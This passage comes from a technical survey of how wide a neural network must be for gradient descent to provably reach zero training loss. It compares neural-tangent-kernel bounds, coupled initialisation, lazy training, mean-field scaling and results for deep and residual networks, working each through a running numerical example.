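(‖X‖/√m) · √(n/λ0) < c√λ0, or m ≥ C n‖X‖²/λ0².

Working with the kernel JJᵀ instead of J would raise the requirement to n‖X‖⁴/λ0³, because a change in J can alter JJᵀ by up to twice the size of that change times ‖J‖.

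The bound on the width is lower when the inputs spread out in many directions. For unit-length inputs, ‖X‖² lies between n/d and n, and for random inputs with n much larger than d it is close to n/d. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi show that λ0 stays above a constant for softplus, the smooth function log(1 + e^z), when the inputs are random and n is between d and a small multiple of d². The condition then becomes md ≥ C n², where md is the number of parameters. When d is at least n, a width of order n is enough.

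The concentration condition also requires less width, because the proof only needs the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel not to fall too low, rather than every entry to be accurate. For activations with slope at most one, including ReLU, this takes 20 log(n) ‖X‖²/λ0 units. With random inputs in the running example, ‖X‖² is about 30, so the requirement is roughly 40,000 units including the constant, compared with 10⁸ in the older proof with the constant left out.

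### The cost of the kink in ReLU

The slope of a ReLU jumps when a unit switches, so a small movement can change the Jacobian abruptly. If at most s units switch for any one input, the Jacobian changes by at most ‖X‖√(s/m). To protect σ, the share s/m must stay below a constant times λ0/‖X‖². In the running example, this means one unit in 300 can switch, whereas Song and Yang's limit on movement allows only one in 12,000.

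It remains to find how far the weights must travel to switch s units for one input. The cheapest way is to move the units that start closest to the switching plane, whose distances from it are roughly 1/m, 2/m and so on up to s/m. Together these movements have a Euclidean length of about s^1.5/m. Setting s to mλ0/‖X‖² gives an allowed distance of order √m λ0^1.5/‖X‖³. The path length √(n/λ0) stays below it if

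m ≥ C n‖X‖⁶/λ0⁴,

which is Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's condition for ReLU. With random inputs the running example needs about 3 × 10¹¹ units. If ‖X‖² is as large as n, the condition becomes n⁴/λ0⁴ again, so the whole gain in width over Song and Yang's general bound comes from the spread of the inputs. Data that share a common direction can lose most of it: if the average inner product between inputs is c, then ‖X‖² is at least cn. Raw images, whose pixel values are never negative, often have this problem unless someone first subtracts the mean.

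The guaranteed speed improves much more than the required width. Reducing the loss by a constant factor takes on the order of ‖X‖²/λ0 steps, which is 300 in the running example, instead of 10⁸.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also prove a version that assumes only that the inputs, and their mirror images, are at least a distance s apart. This version replaces λ0 with a lower bound of order s/n², so it requires n⁹‖X‖⁶/s⁴ units. For the random inputs in the running example, that is about 10³¹ units, more than Du and colleagues need, because the lower bound is far below the true value of λ0.

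Their experiments suggest that even n² parameters are far more than necessary for training. They trained softplus and ReLU networks on 100 or 200 random inputs with random targets, varying the width and the input dimension, with ten runs for each combination. Training began to succeed close to the line md = n, which corresponds to 20 hidden units in the running example.

### Smooth activations and their smaller eigenvalues

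λ0 has different values in the smooth bound n‖X‖²/λ0² and the ReLU bound n‖X‖⁶/λ0⁴, so comparing their exponents doesn't show which bound is smaller. In the running example, nearly all of the ReLU kernel's λ0 of 0.1 comes from the terms beyond ρ², where ρ is the inner product of two inputs. The softplus kernel expands as 0.25ρ + 0.043ρ² + …, and its terms beyond ρ² together add only 0.0007 to the diagonal. The ρ² term contributes about the same amount to the smallest eigenvalue, because its rank barely exceeds the number of inputs. The softplus kernel's λ0 is therefore about 0.001.

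With the correct λ0, the smooth bound is about 3 × 10¹⁰ units, only a factor of ten below the ReLU bound, whereas λ0 = 0.1 would give 3 × 10⁶. The comparison depends on the dimension. With 100 coordinates instead of 50, the ρ² term has more than enough rank, and λ0 for softplus rises to about 0.014.

Das and Golikov state a bound of n²/λ0² for smooth activations with the standard scaling and no condition on the spread of the inputs. Their proof has a gap because it applies the bound on a single unit's movement to the vector of all weights, which can move √m times as far. Correcting only this step gives n⁴/λ0⁴, the same order that Zhu's computer-checked theorem requires for tanh. The stated order is still right because ‖X‖² never exceeds n, which makes Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's condition at most of order n²/λ0².

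### About n^1.5 parameters

Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021), in *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*, train both layers and reduce the number of parameters needed from n² to about n^1.5. Their activation must be twice differentiable, equal zero at zero, and have bounded first and second derivatives. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, meets these conditions. Both layers start with Gaussian weights, and the product of the two layers' standard deviations must be at most of order 1/√(dm). Common initialisation schemes satisfy this bound, which keeps each initial output small, at about 1/√d.

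The saving comes from the output weights. When they train too, the Jacobian gains a block that consists of the hidden units' outputs on the n inputs. This network has no factor 1/√m, so the smallest singular value of that block grows like √m. The rate at which the Jacobian changes with distance is only of order ‖X‖, provided the output weights stay bounded. The weights may therefore travel a distance of order √m/‖X‖, while the proof bounds their path by order √(n/m)‖r(0)‖. Comparing the two gives m ≥ C√n ‖X‖ ‖r(0)‖. For random inputs ‖X‖ and ‖r(0)‖ are both of order √(n/d), so

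m ≥ C n^1.5/d, or md ≥ C n^1.5, up to logarithms.

In the running example this formula gives 632 units, which is too few for the proof. The block of hidden outputs has m rows, so its smallest singular value is zero when there are fewer than n units. The proof therefore needs at least 1,000 units here, and n^1.5 parameters is a realistic count only when d is at most about √n.

The theorem also makes two assumptions that the other bounds do not. The first is that the squared targets add up to at most 1 over the data set, so with 1,000 examples a typical target is about 0.03. With targets of order one, ‖r(0)‖ would be of order √n, and the same comparison would give a width of n^1.5/√d, or about 4,500 units. The second is that the output weights stay bounded at every step of training. The path bound does not guarantee this, since it grows like n^0.25 at the required width. Song and colleagues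 suggest enforcing the bound by projecting the weights back after each step, but they leave that for future work.

In return, they can make the failure probability arbitrarily small. They point out that Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's theorem cannot guarantee success with probability approaching one, even at infinite width.

### Natural gradient descent

One might expect natural gradient descent to need less width, because it corrects for gradient descent's slow progress along eigenvectors of the kernel with small eigenvalues. For the squared loss, it changes the weights by −η Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹r. To first order, this changes the predictions by −ηr, so every part of the residual r shrinks at the same rate.

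Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019) prove in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks* that natural gradient descent converges on the two-layer ReLU network if the initial weights are standard normal and the width is of order n⁴/(λ0⁴δ³). Each step multiplies the squared residual by at most 1 − η. The step size η need not shrink as n grows or λ0 falls, and it can approach 1 in very wide networks. The number of steps therefore depends on neither n nor λ0, although each step requires solving a linear system with n equations.

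The width required for natural gradient descent is no smaller than Song and Yang's for ordinary gradient descent, and it has a worse dependence on δ. The width is no smaller because the proof must allow the weights to move just as far, even though they reach the solution in fewer steps. Each natural gradient step has length at most η‖r‖/σ, so the whole path is of order ‖r(0)‖/σ, the same as Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's bound for gradient descent.

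K-FAC, an approximation to natural gradient descent that requires less computation, also converges in their analysis. The width condition for K-FAC replaces λ0 with the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records only which units are active on which inputs. This eigenvalue is never larger than λ0, so they conclude that K-FAC needs a somewhat wider network.

### The bounds side by side

The table gives every requirement in hidden units, without constants or logarithms and with δ treated as a constant. Multiplying by 50 gives the number of hidden-layer parameters in the running example. Where a bound depends on the spread of the inputs, the value assumes that the inputs point in random directions. The table also includes the bound for ReLU networks with coupled initialisation, which the next section explains.

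| Result | Required width | Main count | Activation | Assumption on the data | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | n⁶/λ0⁴ | units | ReLU | no parallel inputs | 10²² |
| Song and Yang, general | n⁴/λ0⁴ | units | ReLU | λ0 > 0 | 10¹⁶ |
| Song and Yang, "quadratic" | n²S(S + θ²)/λ0⁴ | units | ReLU | nearly orthogonal inputs for n² | 10¹⁴ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | n‖X‖⁶/λ0⁴ | parameters | ReLU | λ0 > 0 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
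| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | n‖X‖²/λ0² | parameters | smooth | λ0 > 0 | 3 × 10⁶ if λ0 = 0.1; 3 × 10¹⁰ for softplus |
| Das and Golikov | n²/λ0² | units | smooth | distinct inputs | 10⁸ if λ0 = 0.1; 10¹² for softplus |
| Song and colleagues | n^1.5/d, and at least n | parameters | smooth | spread-out inputs, squared targets sum to at most 1 | 10³ |
| Zhang and colleagues, natural gradient | n⁴/λ0⁴ | units | ReLU | no parallel inputs | 10¹⁶ |
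| Zhu (2026), coupled initialisation | n⁴/λ0⁴ | units | tanh | λ0 > 0 | 10¹⁶ if λ0 = 0.1 |
| Coupled initialisation | n²/λ0² | units | ReLU | λ0 > 0 | 10⁸ |

The ReLU rows for gradient descent all use the same λ0, so their values are directly comparable, although two of them assume the inputs are spread out. The smooth rows cannot be ranked against them by comparing formulas, because each activation has its own λ0, and Zhu's also includes the gradients of the output weights. The value of 10³ for Song and colleagues belongs in a separate category because it requires very small targets and an assumption about the course of training, and it treats its counterpart to λ0 as a constant.

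## How the scale of the initial weights and of the output changes the required width

The last row of the table gives a width of n²/λ0² for ReLU networks, or 10⁸ units in the running example, without any assumption about the spread of the inputs. Song and Yang's general bound for the same data is 10¹⁶. Most of the difference comes from the scale of the network's output. A network with a larger output multiplier can fit the targets while moving its weights less, so it needs fewer units to keep the kernel stable.

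### Trading width for scale

Consider the network

f(x) = (κ/√m) Σ a_k σ(w_k·x),

where κ is the output multiplier and the standard scaling has κ = 1. Suppose that the network starts at exactly zero on every input. The initial residual is then −y, whose length is about √n for targets of order one. The calculation that follows puts κ into Song and Yang's proof. It is an adaptation of their argument and not a published theorem.

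Multiplying the output by κ multiplies every gradient by κ and therefore every kernel entry by κ². As long as the smallest eigenvalue stays above κ²λ0/2, the residual satisfies

‖r(t)‖ ≤ e^(−κ²λ0 t/2) ‖r(0)‖.

The speed of each unit is at most κ√n‖r‖/√m. The multiplier therefore makes the units κ times faster but shortens the training time by a factor of κ². Integrating the speed gives

‖w_k(t) − w_k(0)‖ ≤ 2√n ‖r(0)‖ / (κ√m λ0) ≈ 2n/(κ√m λ0).

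The allowed movement is still λ0/(12n). Whether a ReLU unit switches depends only on its weight vector, and κ² multiplies both the change in the kernel and the eigenvalue that the proof has to protect. The drift condition becomes

2n/(κ√m λ0) < λ0/(12n), or m > 576 n⁴/(κ²λ0⁴).

With κ = 1 this is Song and Yang's condition. In general it depends only on the product κ²m, so a multiplier ten times larger allows a network a hundred times narrower. In the running example the required width falls from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴ at κ = 10 and to 10¹² at κ = 100. If κ = √m, the factor in front of the sum disappears, and the condition becomes

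m > 24 n²/λ0²,

which is 10⁸ units without the constant.

Larger initial weights have the same effect. Since σ(sz) = sσ(z) for any positive s, a network whose initial weights have standard deviation s computes the same function as one with standard normal weights and the multiplier κs. The scale s does not change the kernel or the movement bound, but it puts the weight vectors s times further from the planes where units switch, so they can safely move s times further. The drift condition is then n⁴/(κ²s²λ0⁴). A network with the standard factor 1/√m could therefore also manage with 10⁸ units if its initial weights were 10,000 times larger than usual and its output still started at zero. (The bounds for weight-normalised networks contain a similar initial scale, α.)

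### Coupled initialisation

A larger multiplier κ does not help if the network starts from a random output, because κ also magnifies that output and training has to undo it. With independent random weights, each initial output has a standard deviation of κ/√2, so for large κ the initial residual has a length of about κ√n. This factor of κ cancels the one in the movement bound, so each unit may still have to move by about n/(√m λ0).

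In coupled initialisation, the two units in each pair start with the same weight vector and opposite output signs, so their contributions cancel and the network's initial output is zero. They stop cancelling once training begins, because gradient descent moves the two weight vectors in opposite directions. The initial kernel is nonzero because the signs enter it only as a_k², which is always 1. It equals the initial kernel of a network with m/2 independent units.

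*Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* (Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues, 2022) used this method to prove the bound of n²/λ0². Munteanu and colleagues credit the method to a 2020 paper by Daniely, which applied it to random inputs, whereas their theorem covers any inputs with λ0 > 0. Their network has no factor in front of the sum, so κ = √m. The usual factor 1/√m keeps the initial output small, and a network whose initial output is zero does not need it. They note that dropping the factor without coupling the units would not improve the earlier bounds.

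Coupling without a larger multiplier does not help much either. It removes the fluctuations in the initial output, but the targets alone still give the residual a length of about √n. Zhu's theorem for tanh combines coupling with the factor 1/√m, and its drift condition is still of order n⁴/λ0⁴. The table shows the drift condition for ReLU in all four cases, omitting constants and logarithms.

| | Random initial output | Zero initial output |
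|---|---|---|
| κ = 1 | n⁴/λ0⁴ | n⁴/λ0⁴ |
| κ = √m | n⁴/λ0⁴ | n²/λ0² |

The proof follows the same steps as the calculation above, but for gradient descent with finite steps. If the residual has decayed up to the current step, each weight vector has moved by at most 4√n‖y‖/(mλ0). The proof allows a movement of λ0/(64n). With ‖y‖² = n, the first quantity is smaller than the second when

m > 256 n²/λ0².

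In the running example this is 2.6 × 10¹⁰ units with the constant and 10⁸ without it. The formal theorem also has a factor of log³(n/δ), most of which comes from a bound on the initial residual that allows for random initial outputs. The initial output here is zero, so that allowance is unnecessary, and the proof's other conditions need only one logarithm.

The concentration condition in this proof also requires a width of order n²/λ0², up to a logarithmic factor. A larger κ would relax the drift condition but would not lower the width in the theorem, because the proof still compares every entry of the initial kernel with its infinite-width value. Lowering the width requires a better way to show that the initial kernel has no small eigenvalue.

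### Lazy training at any width

For very large κ, only the initial kernel matters. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that lazy training, in which a model behaves like its linearisation, occurs in almost any smooth model with adjustable parameters, not just in wide networks, if the model's output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant.

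They compare two effects of a small gradient step. The step lowers the loss by some fraction, and it also changes the model's gradient by some fraction. Training is lazy if the loss falls by a much larger fraction than the gradient changes. For the squared loss, this is the case when

‖f − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²

is far below 1, where Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Multiplying the output by κ multiplies the second derivative by κ and the squared first derivative by κ². If the network starts at zero, the whole ratio falls like 1/κ.

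For a two-layer network with smooth units and independent random weights, Chizat and colleagues bound the average ratio by a constant times

1/√m + 1/(κ√m).

The first term comes from the random initial output, and no choice of κ reduces it. The second comes from the targets and depends only on κ√m. The same two effects appear in the ReLU calculation.

Their convergence theorem allows a more exact comparison. It requires the Jacobian J at the start to have a positive smallest singular value σ, which means that the initial kernel has no zero eigenvalue. If the network starts at zero, gradient flow on the squared loss converges to zero loss at a linear rate whenever

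κ > 32 ‖y‖ ‖J‖ M/σ³,

where J and σ refer to the network with κ = 1, and M bounds how much J changes per unit of distance. For the smooth two-layer networks of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, ‖J‖ is at most of order ‖X‖, M is of order ‖X‖/√m and σ² is of order λ0. Putting these in gives

m > C n‖X‖⁴/(κ²λ0³).

At κ = 1, this is the smooth bound obtained by working with the kernel instead of the Jacobian. The width again enters only through κ²m, so a different proof gives the same trade-off between width and scale.

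The theorem does not cover ReLU, whose gradient jumps, but a separate argument gives the same conclusion. No random weight vector starts on a switching plane, so the smallest distance from the initial weight vectors to these planes is positive. If κ is large enough to keep every weight vector from moving that far, no unit ever switches. The network then stays exactly linear in its weights throughout training, and its kernel stays constant. The loss is convex in this region and gradient flow is well defined, so training reaches zero loss if the initial kernel is positive definite.

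In the running example, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's eigenvalue bound requires about 40,000 independent units for random inputs, or 80,000 units in coupled pairs. These give 4 × 10⁷ combinations of a weight vector and an input, and the smallest of the corresponding distances is typically about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The movement bound falls below this distance when κ exceeds roughly two billion. Neither this estimate nor the argument behind it is a published theorem, but the estimate shows how far scale can replace width, because the network has only about a thousandth of the 10⁸ units that the coupled bound requires.

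Changing the scale cannot reduce the required width below a certain minimum. The kernel can be positive definite only if the gradients for the n examples are linearly independent, which takes at least n weights in independent units. With 50 weights per unit, 1,000 examples need at least 20 independent units, or 40 in coupled pairs. Below this number, a larger multiplier can make the outcome worse. Chizat and colleagues prove that a lazily trained model with too few parameters generally converges to a local minimum that is not global. They observed this when they trained a network with 50 hidden units and 100-dimensional inputs to imitate a network with three units. The 50-unit network reached a low loss from small initial weights but got stuck at a higher loss from large ones.

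### Experiments on the boundary of lazy training

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, tested the role of κ√m in networks with three hidden layers. They trained on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST clothing images sorted into two classes, and varied the width as well as the output multiplier, which ranged over eleven orders of magnitude. To make the output start at zero, they subtracted the network's initial output from its later output, which has the same effect as coupling.

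The multiplier κ at which training stopped being lazy fell as 1/√m with width m. The test errors for different widths, rescaled to a common range, fell on the same curve when plotted against κ√m. Once κ√m reached about 1,000, the test error matched that of a model whose kernel stays fixed at its initial value. When the initial output was not subtracted, training with very large multipliers failed to converge, which fits the calculation for random starts.

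The movement bound's dependence on scale also agrees with an estimate in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020) that each weight has changed by about 1/(κ√m) by the end of training. The experiments and this estimate are for a different loss and deeper networks, so they support the tradeoff between width and scale but not the powers of n and λ0 in the theorems.

### The cost of a large multiplier

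Since the kernel grows by a factor of κ², gradient descent has to use steps smaller by the same factor. Munteanu and colleagues set the step size to λ0/(4n²m). Ignoring the constant, this is 10⁻¹⁵ in the running example, compared with 10⁻⁷ for κ = 1. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) notes that the learning rates in proofs about lazy training are usually inversely proportional to the width. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) finds the same dependence on scale in practice. It studies networks whose output is divided by a number γ, which corresponds to 1/κ. Across a variety of models and data sets, the best learning rate in the lazy regime was proportional to γ².

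The smaller step size does not increase the number of steps, because each step has a proportionally larger effect on the output. Munteanu and colleagues guarantee a given accuracy after about n²/λ0² steps, or 10⁸ in the running example, just as Song and Yang do for κ = 1. Scaling up the initial weights instead of the output leaves the kernel unchanged, so it doesn't require a smaller step size. In both cases, numerical precision limits the scaling. In the example with 80,000 units and a multiplier of two billion, a weight vector moves by at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ over all of training. This is smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 1, so rounding would erase most of the updates.

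The more serious drawback of a large multiplier is that the hidden units hardly change during training. Without one, the units can turn towards directions that are useful for the task, which researchers call feature learning. At a width of 10⁸ in the running example, the weight vectors have a length of about 7, and the movement bound is about 1 for κ = 1 and 10⁻⁴ for κ = √m. With the larger multiplier, the network can only recombine features it had at random initialisation.

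A large output multiplier can harm predictions on new data. Chizat and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG-11 and a ResNet, on CIFAR10 with extra channels in each layer. They compared ordinary training with training at an output multiplier of 10⁷, and checked that essentially no units switched at that multiplier.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
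| VGG-11, lazy training | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, lazy training | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks also failed to fit their training data, although they had enough parameters to do so. In related runs with the unwidened VGG-11, Chizat and colleagues attribute low training accuracy to a poorly conditioned linearised model, one whose kernel has some eigenvalues far smaller than others. This is consistent with the convergence theorems, which guarantee a rate proportional to the smallest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is tiny, the loss still approaches zero in theory but may stay well above it for any practical amount of training.

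Whether lazy training increases test error depends on the architecture and the data. In experiments by Geiger and colleagues, fully connected networks generally had lower test errors in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10 did better when their features could change.

### Mean-field scaling

Making the multiplier smaller has the opposite effect. The mean-field scaling multiplies the sum by 1/m, so the output is an average over the units. This corresponds to κ = 1/√m, so κ√m is 1 at every width and the movement bound no longer shrinks as the network grows. The table compares three scalings for a network that starts at zero, omitting constants.

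| Factor on the sum | κ | Bound on each unit's movement | Width from the drift condition | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/m | 1/√m | n/λ0 | no width is enough | none |
| 1/√m | 1 | n/(√m λ0) | n⁴/λ0⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| 1 | √m | n/(mλ0) | n²/λ0² | 10⁸ |

In the running example, the mean-field bound on each unit's movement is 10⁴, whereas the drift condition requires at most 10⁻⁴. Adding units does not reduce this difference, so a convergence proof cannot rely on the initial kernel. But the network can learn features at any width. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks of increasing width to imitate a three-unit network. The test error stayed close to zero with the factor 1/m, but wide networks predicted poorly with the factor 1/√m.

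*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) proves global convergence for this scaling by representing the network as a distribution of units. Each unit is a point in weight space, and training moves the points. The output is an average over the distribution, so it is linear in the distribution, which makes the squared loss convex in the distribution. As the number of units goes to infinity, gradient flow on the weights becomes a flow of the distribution.

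Even with convexity, a distribution can be stationary without minimising the loss, because training can only move existing units and cannot create one at a distant point where it would lower the loss. Chizat and Bach show that if the infinite-width flow converges, its limit is a global minimiser, provided that the initial units are spread out enough and each unit's contribution scales in a regular way with its weights, as it does for ReLU.

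*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* explains the argument in terms of escape regions. Suppose the flow converged to a distribution that does not minimise the loss. By convexity, there must be hidden weights for which adding a unit with a suitable output weight would lower the loss. If the initial distribution covers the whole space, a positive share of the units always lies near such weights, and gradient flow keeps increasing their output weights. If these units also stay in this escape region, the average squared output weight grows without limit, which contradicts convergence.

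The difficult step is to show that the units cannot leave the region while their output weights grow. For ReLU, this follows from exact scaling. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* constructs suitable regions for other activations, including GELU and SiLU, which are smooth and approximate ReLU only for large inputs. It also corrects Chizat and Bach's earlier proof for bounded activations such as the sigmoid.

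The new theorems require the initial distribution to cover the whole weight space and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Standard Gaussian weights meet both requirements. The theorems also assume, without proof, that the flow converges. Finally, they require technical conditions on how the benefit of adding a unit varies with its weights, and these conditions must hold for every distribution that does not minimise the loss.

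One version for GELU and SiLU also requires the inputs to come from a distribution with a density, so it does not apply directly to a finite training set. Another version covers tanh, GELU and SiLU and allows finite data, but it assumes that the size of the possible benefit has a local maximum at some hidden weights and falls off quadratically in every direction from it. Nobody can check this assumption directly for all the distributions that training might approach.

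For finite networks, these theorems imply that the final loss comes within any chosen distance of the lowest possible value once the width exceeds some threshold. They do not give the threshold, so they give no width for the running example. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* cites a proof by Chen and colleagues of linear convergence on a finite training set under mean-field scaling. But the proof requires linearly independent inputs, so the number of examples cannot exceed the input dimension. It therefore does not apply to the running example, which has 1,000 examples in 50 dimensions.

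### Finite networks whose weights move

Other recent work gives guarantees for finite networks outside the lazy regime but proves less about the final loss. The main theorem of *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* shows that gradient descent gets close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. A separate result shows that exact stationary points are global minimisers unless they lie in an exceptional set. The two results together do not guarantee that training reaches a global minimum.

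Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, bound the training loss by adding Gaussian noise to gradient flow, along with a penalty on large weights. Their result covers networks of fixed depth with smooth activations. The proof does not require the weights to stay near their starting point, and in experiments the Jacobian moved away from its initial value. The expected loss falls at a linear rate to a floor above zero. For networks with one hidden layer, they also prove convergence to zero loss if the noise eventually stops.

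Their required width is of order

max(1, κ)² · βn/λ1, up to logarithms,

where β is large when the noise is weak, and λ1 is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the outputs of the first hidden layer. Since β must be at least of order n/λ1, the width is at least of order n²/λ1². A lower floor requires weaker noise and therefore a wider network.

A larger multiplier raises the required width in this theorem but lowers it in the coupled ReLU network. The networks of Tsipory and colleagues start with a random output, so the initial loss grows like κ². The proof uses the initial loss to bound how much training can increase the probability of a badly conditioned kernel. When κ is large, this bound is weak, so the network must be wide enough to make such kernels extremely rare at initialisation.

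## Deep networks and Transformers

In a two-layer network, a hidden unit switches on or off only when its own weights change. In a deeper network, each layer feeds the next, so a unit in the fifth layer can also switch because weights in the first four have changed. A convergence proof therefore has to show that a small change near the input does not grow too much as it passes through the later layers. The first proofs for deep networks needed widths that were very large powers of n, and in some cases of the depth too.

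### The first bounds

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, study ReLU networks with L hidden layers of m units each. They draw the hidden weights with variance 2/m. Multiplying a fixed vector by such a random matrix roughly doubles its squared length, and the ReLU removes about half of that, so the signal's length stays about the same from layer to layer.

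A perturbation is harder to control because it may point in the direction that a layer stretches most. A single layer can roughly double the length of such a vector, so multiplying the worst cases over L layers gives a factor of 2^L. Allen-Zhu and colleagues avoid this factor by bounding the product of several layers as a whole. They show that, at initialisation, no run of consecutive layers stretches any vector by more than order √L.

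If every weight matrix stays within a spectral distance ω of its initial value during training, at most order mω^(2/3)L units switch in each layer, and the layer's output changes by at most order ωL^(5/2). The exponent 2/3 comes from the same count as in Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's ReLU bound, where the distance needed to switch k units grows as k^(3/2). With many layers the two bounds depend on each other, because switching units changes the outputs, which switches more units. Proving the bounds one layer at a time would bring back the exponential factor, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues describe avoiding this as the most technical part of their proof.

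Allen-Zhu and colleagues also show that, near the initial weights, the squared gradient is at least of order sm/n² times the loss, where s is the smallest distance between two inputs. The gradient there is therefore zero only if the loss is zero, and gradient descent converges linearly if m exceeds some polynomial in n, L and 1/s. They do not state the exponents in the theorem and did not try to make them small.

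Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, lower the required width for a network with one output from n²⁴L¹²/s⁸ to n⁸L¹²/s⁴, up to logarithms. They do this by proving a larger lower bound on the gradient and a smaller upper bound on the length of the weights' path. In the running example, random inputs are at least about 0.9 apart, so the powers of s have little effect on the width. With ten hidden layers, the older bound requires 10⁸⁴ units in every layer and the newer one requires 10³⁶.

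For a single hidden layer, the newer bound becomes n⁸/s⁴. Zou and Gu conclude that it improves on all earlier two-layer results, but their comparison replaces λ0 in those results with Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's loose lower bound, s/n². With the true λ0 of the running example, even the original theorem of Du and colleagues needs fewer units (10²²) than the newer bound (10²⁴).

Their width bound for stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random batch of B examples, is n¹⁷L¹²/(B⁴s⁸). When B = n, the method is nearly the same as ordinary gradient descent, but the bound still scales as n¹³, compared with n⁸ in their result for ordinary gradient descent. Exponents this large come more from the inequalities used in the proof than from the difficulty of training.

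### Why residual connections help the proof

At about the same time, Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, proved convergence for deep networks with smooth activations and all layers trained. The tangent kernel of a deep network is a sum with one term for each layer's weights. No term has a negative eigenvalue, so it is enough to keep one of them positive definite. They use the term for the last hidden layer's weights. Its infinite-width version has a recursive definition, layer by layer, and λ_L denotes its smallest eigenvalue. For a fully connected network their condition is

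m ≥ 2^(O(L)) · max( n⁴/λ_L⁴, n/δ, n² log(Ln/δ)/λ_L² ).

The first term is the drift condition, the second keeps the outputs of each layer close to their normal length at initialisation, and the third is the concentration condition. The powers of n are the same as for two-layer networks. Depth adds the exponential factor because each layer can multiply an error in the kernel by a constant, so an error in the first layer may be 2^(O(L)) times larger in the last.

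A residual network adds the output of each layer to its input instead of replacing it:

x_h = x_(h−1) + (c/(L√m)) σ(W_h x_(h−1)),

where x_h is the vector after layer h and c is a constant below 1. Each layer now multiplies an error by at most 1 + C/L for some constant C, and L such factors multiply to at most e^C. For example, an error that doubles in each of 30 layers grows by a factor of a billion, but one that grows by a thirtieth in each layer ends up only 2.7 times as large.

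The condition for the residual network is

m ≥ C · max( n⁴/(λ_L⁴L⁶), n²/(λ_L²L²), n/δ, n² log(Ln/δ)/λ_L² ).

The kernel here contains a factor 1/L², so λ_L shrinks with depth. With this included, the first term becomes n⁴L², so the required width grows with depth, although the formula seems to show it falling. This term is the largest unless the network has more layers than there are examples. The improvement depends on both the added input and the factor 1/L. Without the factor, each layer could again multiply an error by a constant. Practitioners get a similar effect by starting the residual branches with small weights.

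Du, Lee and colleagues say this result demonstrates the advantage of residual networks. Allen-Zhu and colleagues object that, by their own theorem, fully connected ReLU networks also need only polynomial width, so the exponential factor does not show that these networks are harder to train. Du, Lee and colleagues concede in a footnote that ReLU and a careful initialisation may avoid the exponential factor. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also point out that a bound in terms of λ_L is hard to interpret without knowing how small λ_L is, whereas their own bound uses only the distance between inputs.

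### One wide layer is enough

All these theorems require every hidden layer to be wide. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, 2021) requires only one wide layer in a deep ReLU network, and its proof is much shorter.

Let F be the matrix whose n rows are the outputs of the last hidden layer on the n training inputs. The predictions are F times the output weights, so the output weights contribute FFᵀ to the tangent kernel. The other layers' contributions are positive semidefinite, so the smallest eigenvalue of the whole kernel is at least τ², where τ is the smallest singular value of F. Nguyen's proof uses only the output weights' contribution, whereas the two-layer proof of Du and colleagues uses only the hidden layer's.

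With this choice, there is no longer any need to count the units that switch. The kernel terms for the hidden weights contain the slope of the ReLU, which jumps between 0 and 1 when a unit switches. F contains only the ReLU's output, which never changes by more than its input does, so a small change in the hidden weights produces only a small change in F, however many units have switched.

The proof is by induction on the steps of gradient descent. Suppose that, up to some step, no weight matrix has grown in norm by more than a fixed amount, the smallest singular value of F has stayed above τ/2, and each step has multiplied the loss by at most 1 − ητ²/8. The step lengths are then bounded by a geometric series, which limits how far each layer has moved. Conditions on the initial weights guarantee that this distance is within the fixed amount and that F has changed by less than τ/2 in norm,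 so its smallest singular value stays above τ/2 at the next step.

Nguyen must still show that the loss falls again, and does so by splitting the gradient descent step into two parts. Updating the output weights with F held fixed is a step on a convex least-squares problem, so it lowers the loss by a guaranteed fraction. Updating the hidden layers changes F, and Nguyen treats the entire effect of this change as an error that may cancel at most half of that decrease. Under gradient flow this allowance would be unnecessary, because the hidden layers' kernel terms can only speed up the decay.

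### From n to n³, depending on the initial weights

For a two-layer network, the conditions on the initial weights turn into a width of order n². Nguyen uses LeCun's initialisation, which gives each weight a variance of one over the number of inputs to its unit. The training inputs have length √d, so each hidden output is of order one. FFᵀ is then a sum of m independent terms, and τ² is of order mλ\*, where λ\* is the smallest eigenvalue of one term's average. The gradient for the output weights is at most of order √(nm) · √n, and training lasts for a time of order 1/(mλ\*). The output weights therefore move by at most order

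n/(√m λ\*).

This has the same form as the bound on each unit's movement in the earlier proofs. The difference is in how much movement the proof can tolerate. Song and Yang had to keep each ReLU unit within λ0/(12n) of its start, but here the output weights may move by a constant distance. The requirement becomes

m ≥ C n²/λ\*².

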